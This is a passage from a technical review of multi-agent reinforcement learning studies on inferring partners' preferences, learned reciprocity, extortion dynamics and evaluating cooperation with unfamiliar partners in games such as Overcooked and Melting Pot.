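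| Cover all landmarks | −130.7 | −128.3 | −53.8 |
| Chase a faster agent | −145.2 | −57.8 | −15.0 |

Access to all agents' preferences raised the average in every task, although the gain in covering landmarks was far smaller than the variation between runs. The attention critic did better still in all nine, even though its actors did not see the other agents' weights. The best results therefore came from policies that, like Harsanyi's players, know their own preferences and have learned how their partners tend to behave.

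The gain from global access may have causes other than knowing the preferences. In these experiments each agent's weights were a linear function of its observation, so everyone's weights also carried information about what the others observed, such as their positions. The private version probably also lacked a critic that took the other agents' actions as input. Separating these effects would require drawing the weights at random and using the same critic in both versions.

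Li and colleagues take the poor results of the private version as support for their first theorem. But the weights depended on observations, and their third theorem covers this case, so an equilibrium should exist if the theorem's other conditions hold. The difficulty of learning better explains the private agents' failure. The experiments also do not test generalisation to new partners, since the agents were evaluated with the partners they had trained with.

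### Being told, counting and inferring

If agents can communicate, they can tell each other their preference weights. Li and colleagues suggest this for drone formations and robot swarms, whose members have good reason to be honest. When agents' interests conflict, a partner may gain by lying. For example, a defector in the prisoner's dilemma earns 4 instead of 1 if its claim to be cooperative persuades the agent to cooperate.

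An agent can also count a partner's actions without inferring the partner's preferences. Rădulescu and colleagues' agents estimate a partner's policy from how often it chose each action over a number of rounds. A commuter with a cost weight of 0.7 should take the taxi if its partner does so more than about 64% of the time, so it should take one if the partner did on seven of the last ten mornings. In their 2020 experiments, modelling the partner could raise the chance of reaching a good equilibrium when both agents did it. When only one agent modelled its partner, the outcome was more often the equilibrium that the modelling agent preferred.

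However, counts of past choices become unreliable when circumstances change. If the taxi fare halves, they do not show how many more people will take taxis. An agent that knows its partner's preference weights can recalculate the partner's best choice at the new fare.

*Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making* (Lu, 2023) proposed dynamic weight preference inference, a method for recovering the weights from behaviour. A trained weight-conditioned agent plays many episodes with random preference vectors. The program records the rewards from each episode, adds noise to imitate imperfect behaviour, and stores the noisy rewards with that episode's vector. A second network then learns to predict the vector from the rewards.

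Lu tested this in three single-agent games, including Källström and Heintz's item-gathering and road-crossing games. In item gathering, the mean squared error of the inferred weights was 86% lower than with one older method and 98% lower than with another. With noisy behaviour, the reductions were 84% and 99%. These relative improvements don't show whether the estimates were accurate enough to choose the right response to a partner. Lu planned to test that in Wolfpack by pairing an ordinary wolf with one that could infer its partner's preferences.

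Wolfpack would be a difficult test for a method that infers preferences from rewards. The rewards that distinguish a cooperative wolf from a competitive one arrive only when a wolf catches the prey, which ends the episode. If the program then draws new weights, the information comes too late to use. The wolf would have to infer its partner's preferences from movements, or the program would have to keep the same partner and weights for several episodes.

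### When behaviour cannot identify preferences

Lu's method assumes that the observed agent behaves almost optimally and that only its preferences and the environment determine its average rewards. The second assumption often fails when other agents are present. For example, a wolf that wants a team capture may catch the prey alone because its partner never came, and its rewards then look like those of a competitive wolf.

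Even perfect observation of an optimal agent may leave its preferences uncertain. In the commuters' equilibrium, everyone with a cost weight below 0.72 takes the taxi. Seeing a commuter take the taxi therefore rules out weights above 0.72, but even repeated observations can't distinguish a weight of 0.1 from one of 0.6. These commuters all behave alike while the fares stay the same, so the uncertainty matters only if the fares change and their choices begin to differ.

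An agent's beliefs can also hide its preferences. A hunter that wants the stag still goes for the hare if it expects its partner to play safe. Two such hunters can each take the other's caution as evidence of selfishness and hunt hares indefinitely. They would discover their mistake only if one of them risked going for the stag.

A selfish partner may also have a reason to imitate a cooperative one. In the example of the approaching partner, the agent learns from an approach only because cooperative partners approach more often. If selfish partners also approach with probability 0.8, the probability that the partner is cooperative stays at one half no matter how many approaches the agent sees. Training against honest partners would not prepare the agent for this imitation.

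### Learned embeddings of partners

An agent can respond well without identifying its partner's preferences if it can predict how the partner's behaviour will affect it. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) train networks to summarise the partner as an embedding, a short list of numbers that the policy receives as an extra input. Their method, MIX, has four networks with memory. One learns to predict the partner's next action, one what the partner observes, one the future state of the game, and one the agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how to combine the four embeddings. Training requires the partner's actual observations and actions, but afterwards the agent uses only its own observations and previous actions.

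Three of the four test games included partners that were not used in training. In a simplified form of poker, the partners followed fixed rules for bluffing and calling. In a chase game, the agent was the prey and saw its three pursuers only at close range. In a foraging game, two agents competed for food but had to work together to collect some of it.

In poker, MIX and an older method that predicts the partner's current observation and next action did best with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. In the other two games, every method generally did worse with unfamiliar partners. MIX still matched or beat the alternatives, including a policy with no model of its partner, in most settings. However, a method that predicts future states was slightly better in one version of the foraging game. The results with unfamiliar partners were noisier.

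The poker test may have been the easier one. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues divided the possible partners into regions, each with a single winning counter-strategy, and drew one new partner from each region. If the six training partners covered the same regions, the agent had already practised every counter-strategy it needed and only had to recognise which one to use, with 33 to 50 hands to do it.

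The most useful prediction also varied between games. The embedding trained on the agent's own future rewards contributed most in two of the four games, but in poker, information about the partner's hidden card mattered more. Predicting only the partner's next action generally worked poorly, except in a football game with familiar opponents. A system that always infers the same thing about a partner, whether its weights or its next move, could therefore miss the information the agent needs most.

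To check what the embeddings contained, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from them which partner the agent was facing. Its accuracy was well above chance in all three games tested, and higher than that of a classifier using an untrained network of the same design. But these were familiar partners, and recognising a partner is easier than inferring its preferences. In the foraging game, training had rewarded the partners for behaving differently from one another without changing their goal in the game. The embeddings therefore helped the agent distinguish partners by their behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether a partner with new preferences would receive an embedding close to those of familiar partners with similar preferences.

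## Do agents trained with varied preferences handle unfamiliar cooperators and defectors?

An agent that can recognise its partner still has to decide how to treat it. The two simplest kinds of unfamiliar partner are one that always cooperates and one that always defects. A reciprocating agent cooperates only with the cooperator. A designer can write this rule into the agent, or the agent may learn it from the partners and preferences it encounters in training.

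### A detector for degrees of cooperation

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, wrote the rule by hand and trained a network to recognise the partner. They used two games. In Fruit Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for 20 frames. In Apple-Pear, one player earns 1 for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, and the other earns the reverse. A cooperator takes only the fruit it prefers, while a defector takes both.

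Training a network for every degree of cooperation would take too long, so Wang and colleagues trained one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player. They did this by changing the weights on the two players' rewards. In Apple-Pear, the cooperative policy weighed both rewards equally, and the defecting policy gave the player's own reward three times as much weight as its partner's. Blending the two gives every degree d in between:

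policy of degree d = d × cooperative policy + (1 − d) × defecting policy.

At each step, a partner of degree 0.3 acts like the cooperator with probability 0.3 and like the defector otherwise.

The detector is a recurrent network that observes the game and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues trained it only on partners with cooperation degrees of 0 and 1, then tested it on degrees from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It ranked the degrees correctly, and its output rose almost linearly with the true degree.

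An ideal classifier would not necessarily produce this straight line. Suppose the cooperator turns left 80% of the time and the defector 20%. A partner of degree 0.6 turns left 56% of the time, or about 28 times in 50 steps. An ideal classifier trained only on the two extremes would assign a probability of more than 99.9% to the cooperator. The straight line therefore depends on this network and these games, and may not appear with others. Wang and colleagues also corrected the output with lines fitted to partners of known intermediate degree, so the finished system used those degrees even though the detector's training did not.

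The test partners were blends of the same two policies that supplied the training data. In Fruit Gathering, the main clue was how often the partner fired its beam, so an unfamiliar partner that took every apple without firing might look cooperative.

The agent then sets its own degree of cooperation to its estimate of the partner's degree plus a small bonus. The bonus lets two suspicious agents escape mutual defection. With a bonus of 0.1, for example, two agents that start at 0 can reach full cooperation in ten updates, whereas exact copying would leave them at 0. Against a permanent defector, the agent's degree never rises above 0.1. In self-play, Wang and colleagues' agents reached full cooperation from all four combinations of cooperative and defecting starts.

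Other tests used partners that switched between full cooperation and full defection, every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear. The agent earned more than a constant cooperator would have, and the two players together earned more than they would have with an agent that always defected. Detection became less accurate when the partner switched quickly. In Fruit Gathering, the agent adjusted only 2% of the way towards each new estimate, so it needed about 34 updates to cover half the distance after a switch.

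These comparisons show that the agent avoided exploitation and increased joint welfare, but they do not show that it played a best response. The partner changed its behaviour on a fixed schedule regardless of what the agent did, so a selfish agent in a prisoner's dilemma would have earned the most by always defecting.

### Preferences redrawn and blurred

In Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, agents had to learn reciprocity for themselves. The training method, RUSP, changes how much each agent values the others' rewards. At the start of every episode, the program does the following:

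1. It splits the agents into groups, choosing with equal probability among all the possible combinations of group sizes. Two agents are equally likely to form one group or two groups of one.
2. For each agent, it draws a number between 0 and 1 for every member of its group, including itself, and divides these numbers by their sum. The results are the agent's weights on the members' rewards. Its weights on everyone outside the group are 0.
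3. It shows every agent the full table of weights, but adds separate random noise for each agent. It also draws the amount of noise separately, between 0 and a maximum σ. Each agent knows how noisy its own view is, but not how noisy the others' views are.

For example, an agent that draws 0.9 for itself and 0.3 for its partner has weights of 0.75 and 0.25. An agent alone in its group is purely selfish. A RUSP agent may have only uncertain information about its own weights, whereas a Wolfpack wolf was always given its exact weights.

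Baker tested whether agents trained with many social preferences would still cooperate when they had none, and how they would treat fixed partners that had taken no part in training. In these tests, Baker told every agent, without noise, that it was selfish. Agents had already seen this preference in training, where half of all two-agent episodes had purely selfish weights.

### Why a blurred view can teach reciprocity

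In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0 each. A lone cooperator earns −2 and its partner 4. Cooperating therefore always costs the agent 2 and gives its partner 4. If the agent puts a weight of b on its partner's reward and 1 − b on its own, cooperating in a single round is worth

4b − 2(1 − b) = 6b − 2.

This is positive if b is above 1/3, whatever the partner does. An agent that knows its weights can choose without watching its partner.

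An agent with a very noisy view cannot, but its partner's behaviour contains a clue. Suppose the partner knows its own weights and follows them in a single round. If the two are in the same group, the partner's weight on the agent exceeds 1/3 with probability 3/4, so it cooperates three times in four. If they are in separate groups, it always defects. The agent can then estimate its own weight on the partner:

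| What the agent has seen | Chance of being in the same group | Expected weight on partner | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.25 | defect |
| Partner cooperated | 100% | 0.5 | cooperate |
| Partner defected | 20% | 0.1 | defect |

The agent best satisfies its own preferences by copying its partner. This calculation ignores later rounds, but it shows why Baker expected agents that cannot tell friend from foe to become reactive.

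The clue exists only because grouping correlates the agents' preferences. Fully independent sampling would remove it, and with it this particular reason to reciprocate.

The calculation does not explain why agents still cooperate when they know that they are selfish. A referee raised this question in the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, and suggested that a selfish agent may cooperate because its partner could still be unsure of its own preferences.

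The payoffs support that suggestion because, as in Skyrms's repeated game, reciprocating is the better strategy if enough partners also reciprocate. Baker's training games last ten rounds on average, so two Tit-for-Tat players earn 20 each. When a constant defector meets a Tit-for-Tat player, the defector earns 4 and the other loses 2. A selfish agent therefore does better with Tit-for-Tat than with constant defection if more than one in nine of its partners reciprocates and the rest always defect. Agents that are unsure of their weights could be those reciprocating partners during training.

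A precedent in economics comes from Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, who showed in 1982 that rational players may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds if each is unsure of the other's strategy or payoffs. Without that uncertainty, they would defect in every round.

### Tests against two fixed rules

Baker trained ten runs for each setting and tested the agents in ten-round games. Agents trained without RUSP learned to always defect, while those trained with it learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. They learned this sooner when σ was higher.

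To check that the RUSP agents were not cooperating with everyone, Baker paired them with a policy that always defects and one that always cooperates. The agents defected more against the defector than against the cooperator. This difference was less stable when they were trained without noise.

The test uses held-out partners, but it is an easy one. During training, some partners had strong reasons to cooperate and others had none, so the agents had probably met behaviour close to both rules. Each rule can also be recognised from the first round and never changes.

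Counting defections also doesn't measure what the agent earns. Defecting is the best response to both rules, and against the constant cooperator it earns a selfish agent 40 over ten rounds instead of 20. The selfish agents that had learned only to defect would therefore earn more than every reciprocator on these two tests. Baker's result is evidence of reciprocity, but reciprocity raises an agent's earnings only when its partners reciprocate too.

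In another experiment, Baker changed how evenly agents in a group shared rewards. With equal sharing and no noise, reciprocity never emerged, because each agent puts a weight of either 0.5 or 0 on its partner's reward and knows which. It should therefore cooperate with everyone in its group and defect against everyone else, regardless of what they do. More noise and more varied sharing both made reciprocity emerge sooner. However, the standard for "reciprocal" was low. A policy qualified if it defected at least one more time against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator, whereas Tit-for-Tat would defect nine more times in ten rounds.

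### What the noise has to do

Adding noise was not enough by itself. Baker compared three ways of blurring the table of weights:

| What the two agents see | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Different noisy tables, with separately drawn noise levels | To reciprocate |
| Different noisy tables, with the same noise levels | To cooperate with each other, and often with a constant defector |
| The same noisy table, with the same noise levels | To defect |

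An agent can learn about the weights from the other's behaviour only if the two see different tables. Separate noise levels give it more to learn, because a poorly informed agent often meets a well-informed one and gains by following it. This comparison is the study's best evidence that differences in information, rather than randomness in general, produced the reciprocity.

In most of the experiments, each agent also had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of the policy. This made reciprocity much more stable, probably because it kept behaviour in training more varied after the latest agents had begun to act alike.

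The effect of noise may depend on the game. In Cleanup and Harvest, two games about shared resources, RUSP agents reached group rewards comparable to those of earlier methods, with or without noise. But group reward does not measure how the agents would treat an unfamiliar agent that never cleaned the river in Cleanup.

Two of the NeurIPS referees thought Baker's paper ground-breaking, and two thought it not ready for publication. One referee pointed out that Baker had used only one set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, and two objected that he had compared the method only with selfish agents. The meta-review (NeurIPS, 2020) recommended acceptance but said that the experiments had not thoroughly evaluated the method's robustness.

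### Judging a partner by how it treats others

Reciprocity can also be indirect, when an agent responds to how its partner treated another agent. To test for this, Baker had three agents play a prisoner's dilemma, with two picked at random each round and all three watching. Each agent had a random list of 16 numbers that identified it for the episode.

In the "Hold Out" test, the agent being tested only watched until the last round, when it played a fixed partner for the first time. It defected much more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator, so it must have used what it had seen. Agents trained selfishly or without noise showed no reciprocity in this test.

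The "Prior Rapport" test was harder. The tested agent first played a few rounds with another RUSP agent, and that agent then played against a constant defector. Finally, the tested agent played with both. Ideally it would cooperate with the RUSP agent and defect against the defector. Counting defections could mislead it, because the RUSP agent might also have defected to punish the defector.

The tested agents favoured the RUSP agent, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from perfectly. Only agents trained with noise and a high share of old partners learned to do this. The test also mixes two kinds of reciprocity, since the tested agent had already played the RUSP agent itself. Baker later found that reputations emerged much more reliably when some agents in training had antisocial preferences, but reported this only as an informal observation.

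### Groups help teams form

Baker used a game called Prisoner's Buddy to study teams. Each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. If the chosen agent does not choose back, the chooser loses 2 and the chosen agent gains 1. Sitting out earns 0. The group earns the most, 8 per round, when two pairs form and the fifth agent sits out.

Selfish agents formed no teams and earned 0. RUSP agents formed pairs and usually kept them for the whole episode, although another agent could tempt either partner away.

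In this game, Baker also found that grouping produced more stable teams than a fully random table in which every agent had some weight on every other. There are seven ways to divide five agents by group size, and three of them contain at least one pair. One of these, two pairs and a single agent, is the best arrangement in the game. Agents trained with groups therefore practised with preferences that matched the teams they later had to form. Baker suspected that this explained the greater stability but could not verify it directly.

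The comparison weakens the case for drawing every weight independently. Grouping makes agents' concern for each other mutual. Independent draws cover more combinations of weights but rarely produce a pair of agents who care only about each other. A designer who wants agents to form alliances may do better with grouping, although the benefit might be smaller in games where pairs are not the best teams.

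Agents can also team up against another agent. In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents compete for food that can support only two. They receive a reward of 1 for each step they survive and lose 100 when they die. With enough noise in training, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had teamed up against it. Baker reports higher rewards and fewer deaths than with selfish training, though agents trained in fixed teams controlled the food more consistently. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer, who saw the submitted version, found that rewards and deaths were similar in every condition.

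### Selfish agents with random partners

Agents can learn reciprocity without varied preferences. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), every learning agent is selfish and only the partners' behaviour varies. The agents play 100 rounds of Baker's prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs halved, so cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

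Each learner plays half its episodes against another learner and half against a random partner. A random partner has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The learner isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it has to work this out from the moves.

Some random partners reward cooperation by chance. A simpler kind of random partner responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability x after cooperation and y after defection. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises its expected payoff by 2(x − y) in the next, so the agent gains overall if x − y is greater than 1/2. One in eight such partners meets this condition, but none of the bots that Madhushani and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma did.

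Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods: advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm, and predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards. Before acting, it simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the action that leads to higher predicted rewards. Both methods use a recurrent network whose memory spans the whole episode, and both produced learners that cooperated with each other.

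### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain this result through extortion, in which a player makes cooperation just worthwhile for its partner while keeping most of the gains. Suppose a player never cooperates after its partner defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates earns 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per round, while the extortioner earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The partner should still cooperate, because defecting would eventually earn it 0.

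Weis and colleagues tested each link in the explanation separately:

1. They trained a PPI agent only with random partners. It learned to recognise several fixed strategies during an episode and adapt to each.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the rewards by exploiting its willingness to adapt.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, within episodes and over the course of training.

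If two players followed the 60% rule without learning, their occasional defections would soon end all cooperation. But each can learn that cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 now and makes its partner 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate next, which raises its expected later payoff by 1.2. Both therefore gain by cooperating more often, and as they do, that later gain rises towards 2.

Both ablations ended in mutual defection. In the first, the learner received its random partner's five probabilities at the start, or a signal that its partner was another learner, so it no longer needed to infer anything and could use one policy for random partners and another for learners. In the second, there were no random partners, so the learner had little reason to learn to adapt.

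More information about a partner is therefore not always better. In the earlier stag hunt, recognising a partner raised an agent's average payoff. Here, identifying partners in advance removed the pressure to learn the adaptive behaviour that cooperation depended on. Baker's agents also needed uncertainty, but about preferences rather than strategies.

The ablations show that hidden, varied partners matter, but they do not prove that extortion is the reason. Learners might instead have learned to cooperate with the random partners that reward cooperation, then treated each other the same way. The three-step experiment supports the extortion explanation more strongly for PPI than for A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection.

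The first step is the best evidence about unfamiliar partners. Fixed rules such as Tit-for-Tat use only probabilities of 0 or 1, and a random draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming within 0.1 of a given rule on all five probabilities. The agent had therefore seen very few partners close to these rules, yet it adapted to the ones in the test. The cooperating learners had trained together, so their cooperation does not show how they would treat learners from another run.

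### Noisy, conditional and deceptive partners

The Melting Pot benchmark includes harder partners for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some reciprocate, some keep defecting once the agent has defected, and one cooperates three times, then defects for the rest of the episode. Another defects until the agent punishes it, then switches to Tit-for-Tat.

The table shows what three simple strategies would score with such partners over ten rounds, using the benchmark's payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The real games are more complicated because players must first collect items on a map.

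| Partner | Agent always defects | Agent plays Tit-for-Tat | Agent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Never forgives a defection | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Plays Tit-for-Tat | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperates three times, then defects | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Defects until punished, then plays Tit-for-Tat | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 20.5 | 16.5 |

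Constant defection and Tit-for-Tat have almost the same average across all the test partners, even though only Tit-for-Tat reciprocates. Because the average can hide this difference, researchers need to report results for each partner separately.

The bottom partner also exposes a weakness of Tit-for-Tat. After one punishment, the partner is ready to cooperate, but it and the agent keep copying each other's defections. An agent that punished once and then cooperated would earn 22 instead of 9. Tests with constant cooperators and defectors cannot show whether an agent stops punishing at the right time.

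An agent can also lose reward by testing which kind of partner it has met. A partner that always cooperates and one that never forgives a defection behave identically until the agent defects. Switching to constant defection gains 20 with the cooperator and loses 16 with the unforgiving partner, so it raises expected reward only if the partner is at least 44% likely to be the cooperator. Agapiou and colleagues advise simply cooperating in this situation.

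Noise creates a similar problem. If an agent and its partner both play Tit-for-Tat and the partner defects once at random, they start taking turns defecting, and a second random defection can lock them into mutual defection. Training against a wide range of strategies may help. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents. The trained strategies and one designed by hand also came top in tournaments with noise. But the trained strategies faced the same opponents in these tournaments as in training, so the result shows that they tolerate mistakes more than that they can handle unfamiliar partners.

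An agent can also form explicit guesses about its partner. The agent in *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose descriptions of its partner's strategy and scores each by how well it predicts the partner's next move. After every prediction, the score moves 30% of the way towards 1 if the prediction was right and towards −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a description once its score reaches 0.7. Starting from 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row, by which time a partner that cooperates only three times will already have started defecting. One wrong prediction would then lower the score from 0.76 to 0.23, so a single random defection can push a correct description well below the threshold. The agent outperformed conventionally trained ones in three of four Melting Pot games, across scenarios that included these conditional and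 deceptive partners.

The random partners that Weis and colleagues used in 2026 cover part of this range. They are noisy, and some are conditional or nearly unforgiving. But they remember only the previous round, so none can follow a rule such as defecting after three rounds of cooperation, or forgiving one defection and punishing the second. An agent trained with them encounters many kinds of inconsistency but no planned betrayal. If it learned to trust a partner more with every cooperative round, a partner that waited longer before defecting could do it more harm.

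## How well do policies work with partners built by a different training process?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, five probabilities can fully describe a partner, so a program can generate new partners with very little computation. In a game with a map and many steps, a partner usually has to be a trained neural network, which picks up habits from its training process. If the agent was trained by the same process, the partner's behaviour may be familiar to it even when the partner's preferences are new.

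### Why new weights leave a partner familiar

A Wolfpack wolf with an unseen preference vector is still the partner the other wolf trained with, so the two may share conventions, such as which way each goes round an obstacle. They may also have the same blind spots, since both learned from the same images with the same algorithm.

Cross-play removes some of this familiarity by pairing agents from separate training runs. Suppose four runs each train two commuters with a cost weight of 0.7. Two runs end with both commuters in a shared taxi and two with both on the train. The commuters average −11.25 with their own training partners but −13.58 with commuters from the other runs, because those who take taxis often ride alone.

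If all four runs had ended in shared taxis, cross-play would have given the same −10 as self-play, but the commuters would still be unprepared for a partner who takes the train. Cross-play between runs of one method therefore reveals only the habits that differ between runs.

Cross-play between different methods can also be unfair because the agents used as test partners may resemble one method's training partners more than another's (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *ZSC-Eval*).

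### Partners who prefer tomatoes

In the game Overcooked, two players cook and deliver soup for a shared reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) used it in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* to show that all runs of fictitious co-play shared a habit. This method trains several pairs of agents by self-play, keeps two earlier versions of each partner, and then trains a new agent with the whole pool.

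In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, players can make onion or tomato soup, but tomatoes take much longer to fetch. Every pair learned to make only onion soup. The final agent then ignored a partner who was fetching tomatoes and put onions in the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

Yu and colleagues' own method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, creates partners who want something other than a high score:

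1. The program draws random weights for game events, such as picking up an onion or delivering soup. These weights define a partner's hidden reward.
2. Two networks learn together, one to maximise the hidden reward and the other to maximise the game's reward. The program repeats this to produce 36 biased partners.
3. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour. The program therefore counts how often each event occurs with each partner and keeps 18 partners whose counts differ widely.
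4. It adds 18 partners that learned from the game's own reward with a bonus for varied behaviour.
5. The final agent trains with randomly chosen partners from this pool of 36, always for the game's reward.

The agent's own preferences never change, and each biased partner has its own network and a fixed preference vector. This setup is closer to Madhushani and colleagues' varied bots than to Wolfpack's independent sampling in each episode.

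Yu and colleagues prove that any partner whose actions depend only on the current state of the game is behaving optimally under some hidden reward. But a hidden reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so the proof does not show that random weights on a few events cover the ways people play. It also leaves out partners that respond to the past, such as Tit-for-Tat.

Yu and colleagues wrote simple scripts for partners with strong habits and checked that each partner differed from every partner in the training pool. The table shows the average game reward for Hidden-Utility Self-Play and for the best of three other methods, including fictitious co-play.

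| Kitchen | Scripted partner | Best other method | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in the pot | 23 | 278 |
| Distant Tomato | Does this half the time, otherwise delivers soup | 180 | 235 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in the pot | 335 | 377 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on the counters | 57 | 79 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on the counters | 124 | 121 |

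Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, clearly preferring Hidden-Utility Self-Play. They then tried to score as highly as possible. In the two simplest kitchens, all the methods earned similar rewards. In Many Orders, which has three pots, Hidden-Utility Self-Play earned 383 and the others 317 to 324, mainly because the other agents tended to ignore the middle pot.

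In Distant Tomato, the new agent's advantage was smaller with people than with scripted partners. With people who preferred onions, it earned 340, within the range of the other methods. But it was the only agent that correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some, which it did 1.4 times per game. It also put the wrong ingredient in such pots about half as often as the others.

The method depends on a designer to choose the events. If no event distinguished onions from tomatoes, the random weights could not give a partner a direct preference for one of them. Yu and colleagues list this reliance on a designer as a limitation, along with the computing needed to train so many partners.

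### Testing with the same kind of partner

ZSC-Eval, the toolkit from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, produces test partners in nearly the same way. It rewards each partner for game events using random weights, adds the game's reward so that partners do not sabotage the task, and trains each partner alongside an agent that receives only the game's reward.

It then selects the partners that call for the most varied best responses. Including two partners that behave differently but need the same response would count one skill twice. For the same reason, a stag-hunt test would gain little from several partners that hunt hares by different routes. The toolkit also includes earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.

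An agent's score with each partner is

the agent's return with that partner ÷ the return of a policy trained specifically for that partner.

If the best possible return is 200 with one partner and 20 with another, an agent that earns 100 with the first and 20 with the second scores 0.5 and 1. A plain average of returns would mostly reflect the first partner.

ZSC-Eval might overstate the performance of Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which trains with partners from the same family of rewards as ZSC-Eval uses. To check how well the toolkit predicts performance with people, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their performance with human players and, separately, with each of three kinds of artificial partner. A rank correlation of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order with artificial partners as with people.

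| Test partners | Coordination Ring: rank of Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Coordination Ring: correlation with human ranking | Counter Circuit: rank of Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Counter Circuit: correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | – | 1 | – |
| ZSC-Eval | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Networks that imitate people | 2 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.10 |

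ZSC-Eval seems to favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play only slightly, if at all. In Coordination Ring, it ranked the method one place higher than tests with people did, but so did tests with networks that imitate people, which don't use event weights. In a football game with three teammates, Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for fictitious co-play and 0.81 for the best method. These differences are much smaller than the margins of error.

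The evidence is limited, though. It covers only two kitchens, and ordinary self-play came last with every kind of partner, so only the order of the other four methods was uncertain. A more direct check would be to divide the events into two sets, use one to create training partners and the other to create test partners, and measure whether Hidden-Utility Self-Play's performance drops more than that of the other methods.

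The toolkit also showed that two popular kitchens are too easy as tests, because self-play did well in them and the methods were hard to tell apart. Differences between the methods were clearer when players had to pass ingredients in both directions or choose between recipes. Relative to the best possible score, all the methods did worse with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones. Adding more training partners also helped less with the skilled ones.

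### Held-out partners in social dilemmas

In Overcooked, every player benefits from every soup. The Melting Pot benchmark also contains social dilemmas, so its bots must differ in cooperativeness as well as in habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes how the first bots were made.

A designer decides how a bot should behave and chooses rewards for game events that will teach it that behaviour. When the behaviour is too complicated for a single reward, the designer trains a network to pursue several simple goals and writes a short program that switches between them. One such bot in Cleanup cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. Before using a bot, the designer runs it with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and rejects it if it fails to pursue its intended goal.

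Event rewards are a form of preference, so these simple bots are produced in much the same way as Yu and colleagues' biased partners. The programs add conditional behaviour, which Madhushani and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma bots lacked.

The benchmark also tests whether agents can put a group's convention ahead of their own preferences. In one game, berries ripen faster when more of the plants are the same colour. The four agents being tested prefer red berries but join twelve bots that plant green ones. Agapiou and colleagues expect these agents to accept the green convention.

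In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that maximised the group's average reward. In the stag hunt, the prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well as the selfish ones in training, but closer to random in the tests. These prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. Agents trained with shared draws had the same weakness in the earlier stag-hunt calculation.

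Prosocial training also had benefits. In Cleanup, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. On average across the games, the bots earned more when they played with prosocial agents.

Some scenarios contained no bots and filled every place with copies of one agent. In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained with one algorithm did well with one another but poorly with copies of themselves. Some of these agents had specialised and relied on others to fill the remaining roles. The copied wolves in Wolfpack failed for a different reason, but their policies also depended on having a partner unlike themselves.

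Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with more games, new scenarios and improved algorithms. Selfish agents again did better on average, but this time prosocial agents did best in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Because the scenarios and algorithms had both changed, it is unclear from the two studies which change led to the different result.

In the cooking games, all the trained agents scored close to an agent that acted at random. In one scenario, the random agent beat them all because it stayed out of the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered.

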